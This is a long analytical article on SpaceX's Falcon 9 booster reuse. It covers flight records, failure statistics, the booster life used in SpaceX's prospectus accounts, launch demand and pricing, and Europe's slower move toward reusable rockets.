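Before Block 5, SpaceX flew no booster more than twice. By 5 December 2026 its most-used booster, B1067, had made 37 flights, and no Falcon 9 mission had failed because of a reused booster. But very few boosters have flown often enough to show whether repeated heat and vibration eventually make a booster dangerous.

### From ten flights to forty

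When SpaceX introduced Block 5 in 2018, it expected each booster to make at least ten flights without major refurbishment, according to Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal of at* (2026). SpaceX initially certified boosters for ten flights, then raised the limit to 15, then 20, then 40.

To extend boosters from 15 flights to 20, engineers examined two of them, B1058 and B1060, in depth after their 15th flights. Both had been flying about every two or three months, but B1058 then stayed on the ground for 205 days and B1060 for 194. B1051 had a similar gap of 223 days after it became the first booster to make ten flights, but inspection may not explain the whole wait, because SpaceX launched no Starlink satellites for much of that summer. B1062, the first booster to reach 20 flights, flew again after only 35 days.

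| Flights | First booster to make them | Date | Time since its first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | B1051 | 9 May 2021 | 2 years 2 months |
| 20 | B1062 | 13 April 2024 | 3 years 5 months |
| 30 | B1067 | 28 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| 37 | B1067 | 25 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

Since late 2019, every flight that set a new record for the most flights by one booster has carried Starlink satellites, occasionally with a small customer satellite alongside. SpaceX has therefore risked mainly its own payloads to find out how boosters age.

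B1067 broke the booster reuse record three times in the summer of 2026. It made its 35th flight on 8 June (Pearlman, 2026, *Watch SpaceX set new rocket reuse record with 35th launch*) and its 36th in July. Its 37th ended with a landing on a drone ship (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *SpaceX Falcon 9 booster completes its 37th flight and landing*). The record still stood on 5 December, when B1063 had made 36 flights and B1071 had made 35.

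The day before the 37th flight, *Watch SpaceX set rocket-reuse record on 100th Falcon 9 launch* (Wall, 2026) listed six boosters with at least 30 flights, including B1069, which SpaceX had expended in July on its 32nd flight. Of the 59 Block 5 boosters that had flown by 5 December, 26 had reached ten flights, 16 had reached 20, six had reached 30 and three had reached 35. These counts understate how long a booster can last, because many of the 59 are still young and 13 were Falcon Heavy centre boosters that flew only once.

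B1067 has flown 37 times, and the Space Shuttle Discovery flew 39 times in 27 years. Space Daily cautions against reading much into the comparison, because Discovery went to orbit and back, which a booster does not do.

In March 2020 Shotwell expected that no booster would need more than ten flights, and five months later Musk thought 100 or more were possible. The record has passed Shotwell's figure but is well short of Musk's, so Mogg's October headline, *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected* (Mogg, 2026), overstates the result.

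### The 25-flight life in the accounts

A user-posted article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *35次！SpaceX猎鹰9号火箭复用新纪录* (2026), put a booster's engineering limit at about 40 flights and its planned life at 25. It added that some government contracts bar boosters flown more than five times. The website New Space Economy traces the 40 and 25 figures to SpaceX's share filing. It reports that SpaceX engineered and demonstrated its boosters for up to 40 flights but assumed no more than 25 in its accounts, based on how much it expected to use them.

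The figure of 40 matches the certified limit. "Demonstrated" presumably refers to ground tests and analysis, since no booster has made 40 flights.

Nine boosters have already flown more than 25 times. SpaceX uses the figure of 25 for depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. It explains in its prospectus that it divides the cost of a booster by the average number of flights it expects. To estimate that number, it considers how reliably it recovers and refurbishes boosters, what refurbishment costs, how many launches it has planned, whether customers will accept a much-flown booster, and when Starship will replace Falcon. A booster in perfect condition could therefore have a short accounting life just because SpaceX expected to have no more launches for it.

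That explanation doesn't give a number of flights, but another entry in the prospectus allows a rough check. In the first quarter of 2025, SpaceX wrote off $24 million for a Falcon 9 booster after what it called a post-landing anomaly. The only booster it lost that quarter was B1086, on its fifth flight. With a 25-flight life, a booster that has made five flights still has 20/25 of its cost on the books, so $24 million implies an original cost of $30 million, which matches the cost of a new booster in Musk's 2018 breakdown. A ten-flight life would imply $48 million and a 40-flight life about $27 million. The write-off is therefore evidence against a ten-flight life, but it can't distinguish 25 flights from 40 with much confidence.

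Whether a booster flies 25 times or 40 makes little difference to costs. A $30 million booster costs $3 million a flight over ten flights, $1.2 million over 25 and $750,000 over 40. SpaceX reports that assuming five more or five fewer remaining flights would not have materially changed its operating income for 2025. SpaceX therefore has little financial reason to fly a booster whose condition it doubts.

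The prospectus also mentions "customer acceptance limits" on boosters that have flown many times, again without giving a number. A five-flight limit cannot apply to all US government launches. In April 2025 the National Reconnaissance Office launched satellites on B1071's 24th flight. In November 2026 the US Space Force launched missions on B1081's 29th flight and B1082's 27th.

NASA's astronaut launches, however, would all satisfy such a limit, because none has used a booster beyond its fourth flight. The private Fram2 crew launched on a booster's sixth flight in April 2025. Some contracts may well bar boosters with more than five flights, but the military now routinely flies on much older ones.

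### Missions that failed

Falcon 9 has had four mission failures, including one on the launch pad and one partial failure. This count excludes crashes on landing, which do not affect the payload.

| Date | Payload | What failed | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Space station cargo and a small satellite | A booster engine; the cargo arrived, but the satellite ended up in too low an orbit | new |
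| June 2015 | Space station cargo | A tank in the upper stage burst | new |
| September 2016 | AMOS-6 communications satellite | A helium tank in the upper stage failed during fuelling, and the rocket exploded on the pad | new |
| July 2024 | Starlink satellites | The upper stage leaked liquid oxygen | 19th flight |

All three total losses began in the upper stage, which is new on every launch. The one failure that began in a booster happened on the rocket's fourth launch, with a new booster. This is weak evidence about new boosters in general, because the rocket was new and SpaceX has since redesigned it several times.

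Only the July 2024 failure involved a used booster, B1063. The booster worked normally, landed on its drone ship and has flown 17 more times. After that failure, SpaceX launched Falcon 9 another 355 times by 5 December 2026 without losing a mission. These include all 165 launches of 2025, which Wall counts as fully successful.

Reused boosters have had faults during launch. In March 2020, on B1048's fifth flight, one of the booster's engines shut down seconds early. The other eight compensated, and the Starlink satellites reached orbit. Because the rocket can tolerate the loss of an engine, counting only failed missions can miss problems in the booster.

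### Boosters that SpaceX lost

Landing is a stricter test of a booster's condition than launch, because it depends on particular engines relighting. If wear were making old boosters less reliable, it would probably show up in failed landings before failed missions. Since the start of 2020, SpaceX has lost six boosters during or after landing.

| Date | Booster | Flight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
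| February 2020 | B1056 | 4th | Missed the drone ship and came down softly in the sea |
| March 2020 | B1048 | 5th | Could not slow down enough after the engine failure |
| February 2021 | B1059 | 6th | A protective engine cover had a hole in it, and an engine caught fire and shut down |
| December 2023 | B1058 | 19th | Landed, then toppled over in rough seas on the way to port |
| August 2024 | B1062 | 23rd | Fell over on the drone ship at touchdown |
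| March 2025 | B1086 | 5th | A fire inside the booster made a leg fail shortly after touchdown |

Four of the six were on their sixth flight or earlier, but young boosters also make more of the landings, so the next table divides failures by attempts. It covers all Block 5 boosters since 2018, including those on Falcon Heavy. As in the overall landing record, B1058's last landing counts as a success.

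| Booster's flight number | Landing attempts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 350 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 11 to 20 | 204 | 0 | 0% |
| 21 or more | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |

Old boosters have a slightly better landing record, but the comparison is biased in their favour. All landing attempts by boosters on their 21st flight or later have taken place since 2024, after SpaceX had corrected many early problems, while five of the six failures in the first row date from 2018 to 2021. Since the start of 2022, only two of 586 attempts have failed, one on a booster's fifth flight and one on a booster's 23rd. Boosters on their 21st flight or later made about a fifth of those attempts, so even if age made no difference, there would be a 35 per cent chance that at least one of the two failures involved such a booster. Two failures are too few to show whether old boosters are more or less reliable.

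However, three of the six boosters lost since the start of 2020 had just set a new record for flights by one booster: B1048 on its fifth flight, B1058 on its 19th and B1062 on its 23rd. Only 33 of the 642 landing attempts in that period were on record-setting flights. If losses occurred at random, the chance of three or more being on those flights would be about one in 400.

That figure overstates the case, because the pattern became apparent only after the losses. Rough seas, not an engine or a worn tank, destroyed B1058, and newer boosters have self-levelling legs that make toppling less likely. The record-setters that failed also did so at different flight numbers. Dozens of boosters have since passed five flights without trouble, and B1067 has set 14 records in a row without a loss. But the pattern still supports SpaceX's practice of putting its own satellites on the boosters with the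 most flights.

### What 626 launches can show

By 5 December 2026 SpaceX had launched Falcon 9 on a used booster 626 times. (Used side boosters made another 21 flights on Falcon Heavy.) The 626 include a January 2020 test of the Dragon capsule's escape system, in which SpaceX destroyed the booster on purpose. The booster did not cause the loss of a mission on any of the 626 flights.

A clean record does not mean that the risk is zero. Suppose that each launch has the same chance p of failing because of the booster, independently of the others. The chance of N launches in a row without such a failure is then

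(1 − p)ᴺ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. At any higher risk, a record this clean would be less likely than one in 20. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3 / N

For 626 launches it comes to 0.48 per cent, or about one launch in 209. The true risk could be far lower.

Since the first re-flight in March 2017, SpaceX has launched Falcon 9 on new boosters only 52 times and, as with used boosters, has not lost a mission to the booster. The upper bound on the failure rate for those 52 launches is 5.6 per cent, so the record does not show whether used boosters are safer than new ones, equally safe or more dangerous.

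The bound of 0.48 per cent does not apply to a booster's 35th flight either, because the calculation assumes that every re-flight carries the same risk. If wear matters, a 35th flight is riskier than a second. Almost half of the 626 launches were on boosters making their tenth flight or earlier. The table below repeats the calculation for older boosters alone, using the exact formula because 3/N is too high when N is small.

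| Booster's flight number | Falcon 9 launches | Missions lost to the booster | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 626 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 11 or more | 323 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 21 or more | 116 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 26 or more | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 31 or more | 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 35 or more | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| exactly 35 | 3 | 0 | 63% |

The bounds rise because there are fewer launches to learn from, not because anything has gone wrong. But the launch record alone cannot rule out a serious problem that begins late in a booster's life. Suppose boosters were perfectly safe for 30 flights and then had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the mission on each flight. SpaceX would still have had a 36 per cent chance of completing the 20 launches by boosters past their 30th flight without a loss. Inspections may give SpaceX good reason to believe that no such problem exists.

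Those 20 launches also involved only four boosters, which may not be typical. A booster with a hidden weakness is more likely to crash on landing before it reaches 30 flights, so the survivors may be sturdier than the rest. SpaceX also chooses which boosters to expend, and it has expended seven Falcon 9 boosters that had made between 11 and 32 flights. If it tends to choose the most worn ones, the remaining fleet will also look more durable than the average booster.

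The seven expended boosters are also evidence that old boosters can be reliable. All completed their last missions, which were for outside customers with demanding payloads. The oldest was B1069, whose 32nd and final flight carried a robotic spacecraft for servicing satellites. Two months earlier, B1071 had launched a South Korean satellite and dozens of smaller payloads on its 33rd flight. The other 18 flights beyond a booster's 30th carried Starlink satellites.

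Evidence about the oldest boosters comes mostly from Starlink launches, so it may now accumulate more slowly. Wall (2026) reports in *A vision of the future* that SpaceX launched no Starlink satellites on Falcon 9 in November 2026, the first such month in four years. Booster B1067 needs three more flights to reach the certified limit of 40, and as of 5 December it had not flown in more than three months.

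## Was there enough demand, and did launches get cheaper?

The sceptics' case has held up better on demand and price than on any other point. Israël of Arianespace had said that partial reuse brings its full benefit at 35 to 40 launches a year. SpaceX launched 165 Falcon rockets in 2025, more than four times that many, but 122 of them carried its own Starlink satellites. The 43 launches for customers were just above Israël's range. The list price, adjusted for inflation, is only slightly lower than it was before reuse.

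### Who the launches were for

In its prospectus, SpaceX divides its launches since 2023 into customer launches and its own. A launch counts as a customer's if the main payload belongs to someone outside the company and SpaceX plans the mission around it. For earlier years, the table counts dedicated Starlink launches and Falcon Heavy's first test flight in 2018 as SpaceX's own. It leaves out the capsule escape test of January 2020. The 2026 figures combine first-quarter data from the prospectus with second-quarter data from SiliconANGLE (2026), which may include a Starship test.

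| Year | Launches | For customers | SpaceX's own | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 2017 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 2018 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 2019 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2020 | 25 | 11 | 14 | 56% |
| 2021 | 31 | 14 | 17 | 55% |
| 2022 | 61 | 27 | 34 | 56% |
| 2023 | 96 | 33 | 63 | 66% |
| 2024 | 134 | 45 | 89 | 66% |
| 2025 | 165 | 43 | 122 | 74% |
| First half of 2026 | 78 | 17 | 61 | 78% |

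Total launches passed Israël's threshold in 2022. Customer launches passed it only in 2024, seven years after the first re-flight, and fell back to a rate of 34 a year in the first half of 2026.

Arianespace could not have competed for all of those customers. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 national security missions for the US government and five flights to the space station for NASA, which leaves at most 27 launches for everyone else. If Arianespace had won all 27 and added the five European government launches it expected each year, it would have had 32. These figures support Israël's view that Europe lacked the demand. In 2016 *SpaceX's Reusable Falcon 9* went further, pointing out that only the American and Chinese governments launched often enough to reach such rates, and that even their demand might be insufficient.

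The idle-factory argument also holds if Starlink is left out. Only eight of the 165 launches in 2025 used a new booster. With nine engines in each new booster and one in every upper stage, SpaceX needed about 237 new engines that year. In 2016, when it launched eight rockets and re-flew none, it needed 80. Reuse therefore did not idle the engine line, but customer launches account for only about 62 of the 237 engines. Without Starlink, the line would have made fewer engines than in 2016, even though customers were buying five times as many launches. SpaceX's accounts show a small cost of this kind. Its charges for surplus and obsolete stock in the launch business rose by $51 million in 2025, mainly because it needed fewer parts as reuse increased.

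### Falcon 9 in Webb's model

Webb's model gives a range of 15 to more than 100 flights a year, which covers almost any launch rate. Musk's estimate that reuse cost at least $1 billion to develop allows a more precise test. If SpaceX spent $1 billion evenly over five years and then gained $20 million per flight for five years, it needed 25 flights a year to earn a 20 per cent return.

From 2017 to 2021, the first five years of re-flights, customer launches averaged about 15 a year. On those assumptions, that rate gave a return of about 8 per cent. Including SpaceX's own launches raises the average to 22 a year and the return to about 17 per cent. An investor who used Webb's method and correctly predicted the launch rate would still have rejected the project.

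The result depends on counting only the first five years of operation. In the next four years SpaceX launched Falcons 456 more times, 148 of them for customers. A 20 per cent hurdle rate discounts those later gains heavily, but Webb's ten-year example excludes them entirely. The model suited companies that had to justify reuse as a separate investment with a deadline. SpaceX could wait longer, and it had another use for the rocket.

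### Demand that SpaceX found and demand that it made

Customer launches grew from eight in 2016 to 45 in 2024, although Slack and Gugkaev had expected a flat market for large communications satellites. The sceptics may have underestimated the market, but part of the growth was business that rivals lost. Russia's Soyuz left the Western market after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Europe had no large rocket in service between Ariane 5's last flight in July 2023 and Ariane 6's first a year later. The growth is also little evidence for or against Matsumori's prediction that lower prices would bring more launches, because prices hardly fell.

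The better evidence for elastic demand comes from small satellites. SpaceX sells space on its Transporter missions by the kilogram, so dozens of satellite owners can share one rocket. After SpaceX raised its prices in 2022, the trade newsletter Payload reported a price of $6,500 per kilogram, well below the alternatives, and a two-year wait for a place. Many buyers evidently wanted launches at that price. But because so many small satellites fit on one rocket, they add only a few launches a year.

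The evidence better supports the other reading, that SpaceX had to create the demand itself. SpaceX made 69 more launches in 2025 than in 2023, and launches of its own payloads accounted for 59 of that increase. Customers' payloads made up 312 tonnes, or 14 per cent, of the 2,213 tonnes it put into orbit in 2025.

SpaceX announced its satellite network, Starlink, in January 2015, 11 months before it landed a booster, so it developed the rocket and the rocket's largest customer at the same time. This does not quite fit the account in its prospectus, where SpaceX says that it recognised what its launch business could make possible once it had achieved reuse, and that this led to Starlink.

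Starlink has so far earned enough to pay for its launches, which matters because any company can raise its launch rate by launching things for itself. The division that runs Starlink made an operating profit of $469 million in 2023, $2.0 billion in 2024 and $4.4 billion in 2025. Subscribers rose from 2.3 million to 8.9 million over the same period, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). The profits already account for launch costs, which SpaceX adds to the cost of the satellites on board and writes off over their working lives. Astorg had warned that the new constellations might fail like those of the 1990s, but Starlink has not.

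Reuse seems to account for much of that profit. At Musk's 2018 figure of $50 million for a Falcon 9, 122 expendable launches would cost $6.1 billion. An expendable Falcon 9 can carry more, so if SpaceX used all of that capacity, it could lift the same mass in about 94 launches, for $4.7 billion. Spaceflight Now cites an Ars Technica report that a launch with a reused booster costs SpaceX $15 million, so 122 of them would cost $1.8 billion. Reuse would then save between $2.9 billion and $4.3 billion a year, compared with Starlink's operating profit of $4.4 billion. The comparison is rough because SpaceX's accounts spread the cost of a launch over several years. Still, it suggests that Starlink would have been a far weaker business on expendable rockets, and that SpaceX might not have built it on this scale.

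Most sceptics assumed that a rocket company could not control how many launches were needed. Webb made an exception for a company with its own satellite constellation, as SpaceX now has with Starlink. He did not mention that Starlink also helps SpaceX keep its crews and launch pads working at a steady rate, which a company that depends on outside customers cannot do. Customers' satellites often arrive late, and SpaceX then launches its own instead.

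SpaceX can also take Starlink's demand away from Falcon 9. The rocket's 100th launch of 2026 was due on 25 August, according to *SpaceX will set rocket-reuse record on 100th Falcon 9 launch*, a pace of about three a week. By 5 December the total was 127, a pace of less than two a week since August, and Falcon 9 launched no Starlink satellites in November. SpaceX told investors that it expects Falcon 9 launches to decrease as Starship takes over. If Starlink moves entirely to Starship, Falcon 9 will be left with its outside customers and a launch rate close to Israël's threshold.

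### The price forecasts of 2016

In March 2016, a year before the first re-flight, Shotwell said that reusing the booster could save 30 per cent. If SpaceX passed all of that on to customers, the list price would drop from $61.2 million to $42.8 million.

The next month, the investment bank Jefferies made its own estimate for investors in satellite operators. SpaceX published no accounts, so the bank started from the list price and guessed the company's gross margin, the part of the price left after the direct costs of a launch. It used Musk's figure of about 75 per cent for the booster's share of the cost and assumed each booster would fly 15 times.

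| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| List price | $61.2M |
| Direct cost of a launch, at a 40% gross margin | $36.7M |
| Cost of the booster, at 75% of the direct cost | $27.5M |
| Cost of the booster per flight, over 15 flights | $1.8M |
| Saving per launch | $25.7M |
| Price if customers receive half of the saving | $48.3M (21% lower) |
| Price if customers receive all of it | $37M (up to 40% lower) |

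The booster's cost per flight and the saving from reuse follow from Jefferies' assumptions. Subtracting the whole saving from the list price gives $35.5 million, slightly less than the $37 million the bank published, so it may have rounded or allowed for some other cost.

Jefferies's estimate of the saving from reuse was high for two reasons. It applied Musk's 75 per cent, which referred to the cost of the rocket, to a total that also included propellant and the work of launching, and it allowed almost nothing for refurbishment. With Musk's later figure of 60 per cent for the booster and Shotwell's $3 million for refurbishment, the saving falls to about $17.6 million, or 29 per cent of the list price, which is close to Shotwell's 30 per cent. Her figure was therefore a reasonable estimate of what reuse could save, but it would be correct as a price forecast only if SpaceX passed the entire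 saving on to its customers.

Jefferies' range of 21 to 40 per cent covered only cases in which SpaceX passed on at least half of the savings to customers. Jefferies did not predict how much SpaceX would pass on.

### The list price since 2014

The table gives SpaceX's list price for a standard Falcon 9 launch. The last column converts each price to January 2026 dollars using each year's January value of the US consumer price index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

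| Year | List price | In January 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $56.5M | $79M |
| 2016 | $61.2M | $84M |
| 2018 | $62M | $81M |
| 2022 | $67M | $78M |
| 2024 | $69.75M | $74M |
| 2025 | $70M | $72M |
| 2026 | $74M | $74M |

The 2014 price comes from The Space Review, the 2024 price from SpaceX's own price sheet, and the 2022, 2025 and 2026 prices from Spaceflight Now. Inflation was fast in 2022, so using a later month would lower that year's converted figure by up to $4 million.

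The list price rose by 31 per cent between 2014 and 2026, but after inflation it fell by 6 per cent, or by 12 per cent if the comparison starts in 2016. In 2014 the rocket could send 4.85 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit, and today's standard price covers 5.5 tonnes. After inflation, the price per kilogram to that orbit is therefore about 17 per cent lower than in 2014.

The actual price cut is well short of every forecast. In January 2026 dollars, Shotwell's 30 per cent cut would have meant a price of about $59 million, and Jefferies' range is $51 million to $66 million. The $5 million to $7 million that SpaceX mentioned in 2014 would now be $7 million to $10 million.

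List prices are a starting point for negotiation, but the prospectus suggests that actual prices are similar. Sales of ordinary launches, which SpaceX calls launch services, made up 63 per cent of the launch business's revenue in 2025, or about $2.6 billion. SpaceX books its space station flights for NASA separately. Dividing the $2.6 billion among the other 38 customer launches gives an average of about $68 million, close to that year's list price of $70 million. Prices vary widely around that average because the military pays extra for special requirements. SpaceX reports that its average price per launch was roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024.

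Falcon 9 was cheap compared with its rivals before SpaceX reused any part of it. In its prospectus, SpaceX cites NASA for the claim that the first version of the rocket cut the cost of reaching orbit in 2010 to about $2,700 per kilogram, 85 per cent below the historical average of $18,500. The year is wrong, because Jones's figure rests on the 2018 list price and a much later and more powerful version. But SpaceX itself still attributes the reduction to a rocket with no reusable parts.

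### Why the price did not follow the cost

Musk's reason in March 2017, The Space Review reported, was that SpaceX first had to earn back what it had spent on reuse. That was a good reason then, but it should have applied to only about 42 launches, and SpaceX had reflown boosters more times than that before it raised the price in 2022.

By then the company was paying for a larger development programme, Starship. Its launch business spent $3.0 billion on research and development in 2025, mostly on Starship, up from $1.5 billion in 2023. Sales of launches and related services in 2025 left $2.7 billion after direct costs, so the money from Falcon's customers did not cover the research and development.

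On its 2024 price sheet, SpaceX says that the price adjustments made that January "account for inflation". Inflation is a fair explanation for the recent increases, since consumer prices rose by 16 per cent between January 2022 and January 2026 and the list price rose by 10 per cent. The increase from 2014 to 2016 is harder to explain this way, because the list price rose by 8 per cent while consumer prices rose by about 1 per cent. Inflation also does not explain why the price didn't fall. If SpaceX's costs had fallen by 30 per cent and it had passed the saving on, the price would have dropped sharply despite inflation.

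Competition is probably the main reason. A company with lower costs than its rivals only needs to charge slightly less than they do, even if that is well above its own costs. A contributor to The Space Review predicted this in early 2016. SpaceX gave no public reason for raising prices on its Transporter missions, but the newsletter Payload attributed the increase to a mixture of inflation and pricing power, since small-satellite owners already faced a two-year queue.

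The nearest rivals were still new or unfinished when SpaceX set its 2026 price. Rocket Lab expected to charge about $55 million for its reusable Neutron, which had not flown. Blue Origin's New Glenn had made only two flights by the end of 2025. Spaceflight Now cites an estimate of about $68 million for a New Glenn launch. The rocket can carry 13 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit, more than twice the payload covered by Falcon 9's standard price. If Blue Origin can launch regularly at that price, SpaceX will have a reason to lower its own.

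Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, an analysis for the consultancy Analysys Mason, say that customers increasingly depend on SpaceX and that barriers to competition are rising. SpaceX says it launched more than 80 per cent of all mass sent into orbit in 2025, but this figure exaggerates its hold on customers because most of that mass was its own Starlink satellites. Excluding SpaceX's own payloads, its share could be as low as 36 per cent. However, much of the rest flew on Chinese and Russian rockets, which most Western satellite owners cannot use.

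### What the accounts show about cost

Before 2026, outsiders had to estimate SpaceX's finances, as Jefferies did. The prospectus gives three years of results for the launch business, which SpaceX calls the Space segment. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,557 | 3,796 | 4,086 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,669 | 1,541 | 1,352 |
| Research and development | 1,538 | 1,835 | 3,004 |
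| Other costs | 351 | 399 | 387 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1 | 21 | −657 |

Starship caused the Space segment's loss in 2025. Without research and development spending, the segment would have made an operating profit of $2.3 billion. Its revenue also excludes most Falcon launches, because SpaceX books no income when it launches Starlink satellites. In the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, Space was the smallest of the company's three segments, with revenue of $962 million.

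The cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, fell by 19 per cent in two years while customer launches rose by 30 per cent. SpaceX attributes most of the fall to reuse. Boosters that fly more often lose less of their value on each flight, which reduced costs by $80 million in 2024 and a further $240 million in 2025. A smaller part of the fall, about $113 million over the two years, was not a saving but shared launch costs that moved to Starlink's accounts as its share of launches grew.

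Over the same period the segment's gross margin rose from 53 to 67 per cent. In 2016 Jefferies had assumed 40 per cent, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the segment includes capsules and government development work. Costs fell while average prices stayed about level, so SpaceX kept the savings.

In its discussion of these results, SpaceX says that reuse has lowered its internal cost of launch. It does not say by how much, state what a Falcon launch costs, or separate Falcon's costs from Dragon's. Kasaboski and colleagues also found that the filing did not resolve key questions about the cost structure.

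The accounts allow a rough upper limit on the cost per launch. Dividing the 2025 cost of revenue by 43 customer launches gives $31 million each, including the capsules and the government work. The same calculation for 2023 gives $51 million. SpaceX could make customer launches look cheap by charging too much of the shared cost to Starlink, so a combined figure is a useful check. Starlink's division spent $4.2 billion on capital equipment in 2025, which covers satellites, ground stations and launches. Adding the 2025 cost of revenue used above and dividing by all 165 launches gives about $34 million per launch, satellites included. New boosters may appear elsewhere in the accounts, but at $30 million each, the eight that SpaceX introduced that year would add less than $2 million per launch.

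These limits exclude administration and research, but they put the direct cost of an average launch well below the $50 million figure that Musk gave in 2018 for a new rocket. They are also compatible with the $15 million that Ars Technica reported, though they cannot confirm it. Jefferies' 2016 assumptions imply nearly the same cost. The bank's estimate of the direct cost, minus the saving it expected from reuse, is $11 million, or $15 million in January 2026 dollars. Some of that agreement must be luck, since Jefferies guessed the margin and overstated the booster's share of the cost. If the reported figure is right, the bank came close on how reuse would affect SpaceX's costs, but even the smallest price cut it forecast was too optimistic.

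## How rival companies and agencies changed their plans

SpaceX published no accounts until 2026, so its rivals had to decide about reuse years before they could check how much it saved. Their spending is better evidence of their beliefs than their statements, though governments also buy rockets to protect jobs and independence. After 2015 nearly all the rivals put money into reuse, but very few admitted that they had been wrong.

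### Europe pays for demonstrators

ESA's member states chose Ariane 6, an expendable rocket, in December 2014, a year before SpaceX landed a booster. At the same meeting they stopped funding an upgrade of Ariane 5 that would have cost about €1.25 billion. Ariane 6 has since cost just over €4 billion to develop, according to European Spaceflight's *Europe will Introduce a Reusable Launch Vehicle in the 2030s*.

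Within a year of that decision, a small team from CNES and Ariane's manufacturer had begun work on Prometheus, a cheap, reusable engine that burns methane. Engineers in Israël's own industry were already designing a reusable engine when he said in 2016 that Europe had too few launches for reuse. Their work was compatible with his view, since a new engine takes many years to develop and the market might have changed by the time it was ready.

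ESA took on the Prometheus engine in 2017. In November 2019 it added Themis, a test booster that uses the engine to take off and land. A French Senate report had urged Europe to start on reuse at once. When ESA signed the first Themis contract in December 2020, for €33 million, it said the programme would provide information on "the economic value of reusability for Europe". Wörner, who still ran the agency, had been unsure of that value two years earlier.

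ESA's *Signing secures next steps for reusable rocket demonstrations* (2024) announced about €230 million more for Themis and Prometheus together, and the European Union has contributed €39 million to Themis, according to EMSNow's *Europe’s Reusable Launch Vehicle Efforts* (2025). With the earlier award, this comes to about €300 million, not counting previous contracts for Prometheus. In 2024 Toni Tolker-Nielsen, then ESA's director of space transportation, told SpaceNews that Ariane 6 would need a subsidy of €290 million to €340 million a year to cover its operating costs. Europe treated reuse as a research project, and was ready to spend about as much on subsidizing one year of its expendable rocket as on all three awards.

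The research has also been slow. The table shows when officials expected Themis to make its first flight, a short hop. The 2019 and April 2025 dates come from European Spaceflight's *First Themis Test Flight Likely to Slip to 2026*.

| Date of forecast | Expected first flight |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | 2022 |
| December 2020 | 2023 |
| April 2025 | by the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | first quarter or spring of 2026 |
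| October 2026 | uncertain for 2026 |

ArianeGroup moved the Themis test booster to the Esrange launch site in northern Sweden in June 2025. The following January, the site was under snow and ESA was "waiting for spring" (European Spaceflight, *ESA “Waiting for Spring” to Launch Themis Reusable Rocket Demonstrator*). In October, Géraldine Naja, who now held Tolker-Nielsen's post, was not sure that Themis could fly before winter and promised a decision by the end of November (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA Director "Not Sure" Themis Will Make Its First Flight in 2026*). ArianeGroup had just fuelled the booster in a second rehearsal. It also fired Prometheus engines in Germany that month, but those tests were not part of the preparations for the hop (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA Confirms Latest Prometheus Tests Not Connected to Themis Hop Preparations*). Themis still had not flown in mid-November, whereas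 SpaceX's equivalent, Grasshopper, made its first hop in September 2012.

Callisto, a second test vehicle, dates from 2015 and is a joint project of the French, German and Japanese space agencies. Its first flight has slipped to 2027, according to European Spaceflight's *CNES Call Reveals Inaugural Callisto Flight Test Pushed to 2027* (2025).

### What European officials conceded

On a visit to ArianeGroup's engine site at Vernon in December 2021, France's economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, announced that the company would build a reusable launcher and have it in service by 2026. "We didn't believe in it," he said of reuse, adding that Europe had fallen behind the Americans as a result (AFP, *European space firm to build small, reusable launcher*, 2021).

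The French government's *Présentation de la stratégie spatiale par Bruno Le Maire* (2021) set aside €1.5 billion for space. One of its two priorities was to catch up in areas such as reusable launchers and constellations. But Le Maire, who admitted the mistake about reuse, also protected the workforce that Charmeau had worried about, with a guarantee that Vernon would have enough work for seven Ariane 6 rockets a year.

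The small launcher became Maia, which ArianeGroup's subsidiary MaiaSpace is developing. Its booster is meant to land on a barge, and MaiaSpace hopes to use each one five times, according to ASME's *European Rocket Makers Aim for Reusability*. On Falcon 9's figures, even this modest target would cut the cost per kilogram by about a quarter. MaiaSpace has developed the booster largely without waiting for Themis, even though Maia is the only rocket planned to use Themis's technology directly.

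André-Hubert Roussel, who succeeded Charmeau at ArianeGroup, at first rejected reuse for Ariane 6 but later planned reusable rockets. De Selding reported in *ArianeGroup* that Roussel said, soon after taking over, that the company would not reuse part of Ariane 6 even if it had all the technology, because SpaceX's approach relies on many launches every year. In a later article, de Selding reported that Roussel now wanted a family of small, medium and heavy rockets, all fully reusable, starting at the end of the decade. Roussel still saw the payload penalty and the need for a high launch rate as drawbacks of reuse. He thought that making the whole family reusable might reduce them, presumably because flights of rockets that share engines and stages would count toward the same launch rate.

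In April 2023 Israël gave a new reason for the decision not to make Ariane 6 reusable. He told the radio station franceinfo that Europe had designed the rocket "with the technologies that were available", and that a reusable successor would come in the 2030s. European Spaceflight objected that SpaceX had brought a booster down softly in the ocean in April 2014, eight months before ESA adopted Ariane 6. The site left open whether Europe could have developed the technology in time, but argued that the cancelled Ariane 5 upgrade would have given Europe several more years to try.

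Israël's account is partly right. No booster had landed intact when ESA made its choice, and Europe was far from being able to land one. About three years after SpaceX's first landing, the Assemblée nationale's *Reusable space launchers*, a briefing for French members of parliament, still found that Europe had neither a powerful reusable engine nor the skill to bring a stage back. But Europe lacked the technology in part because it had not paid for it earlier. Ariane 6 did not fly until July 2024, by which time its designers had seen more than eight years of Falcon 9 landings.

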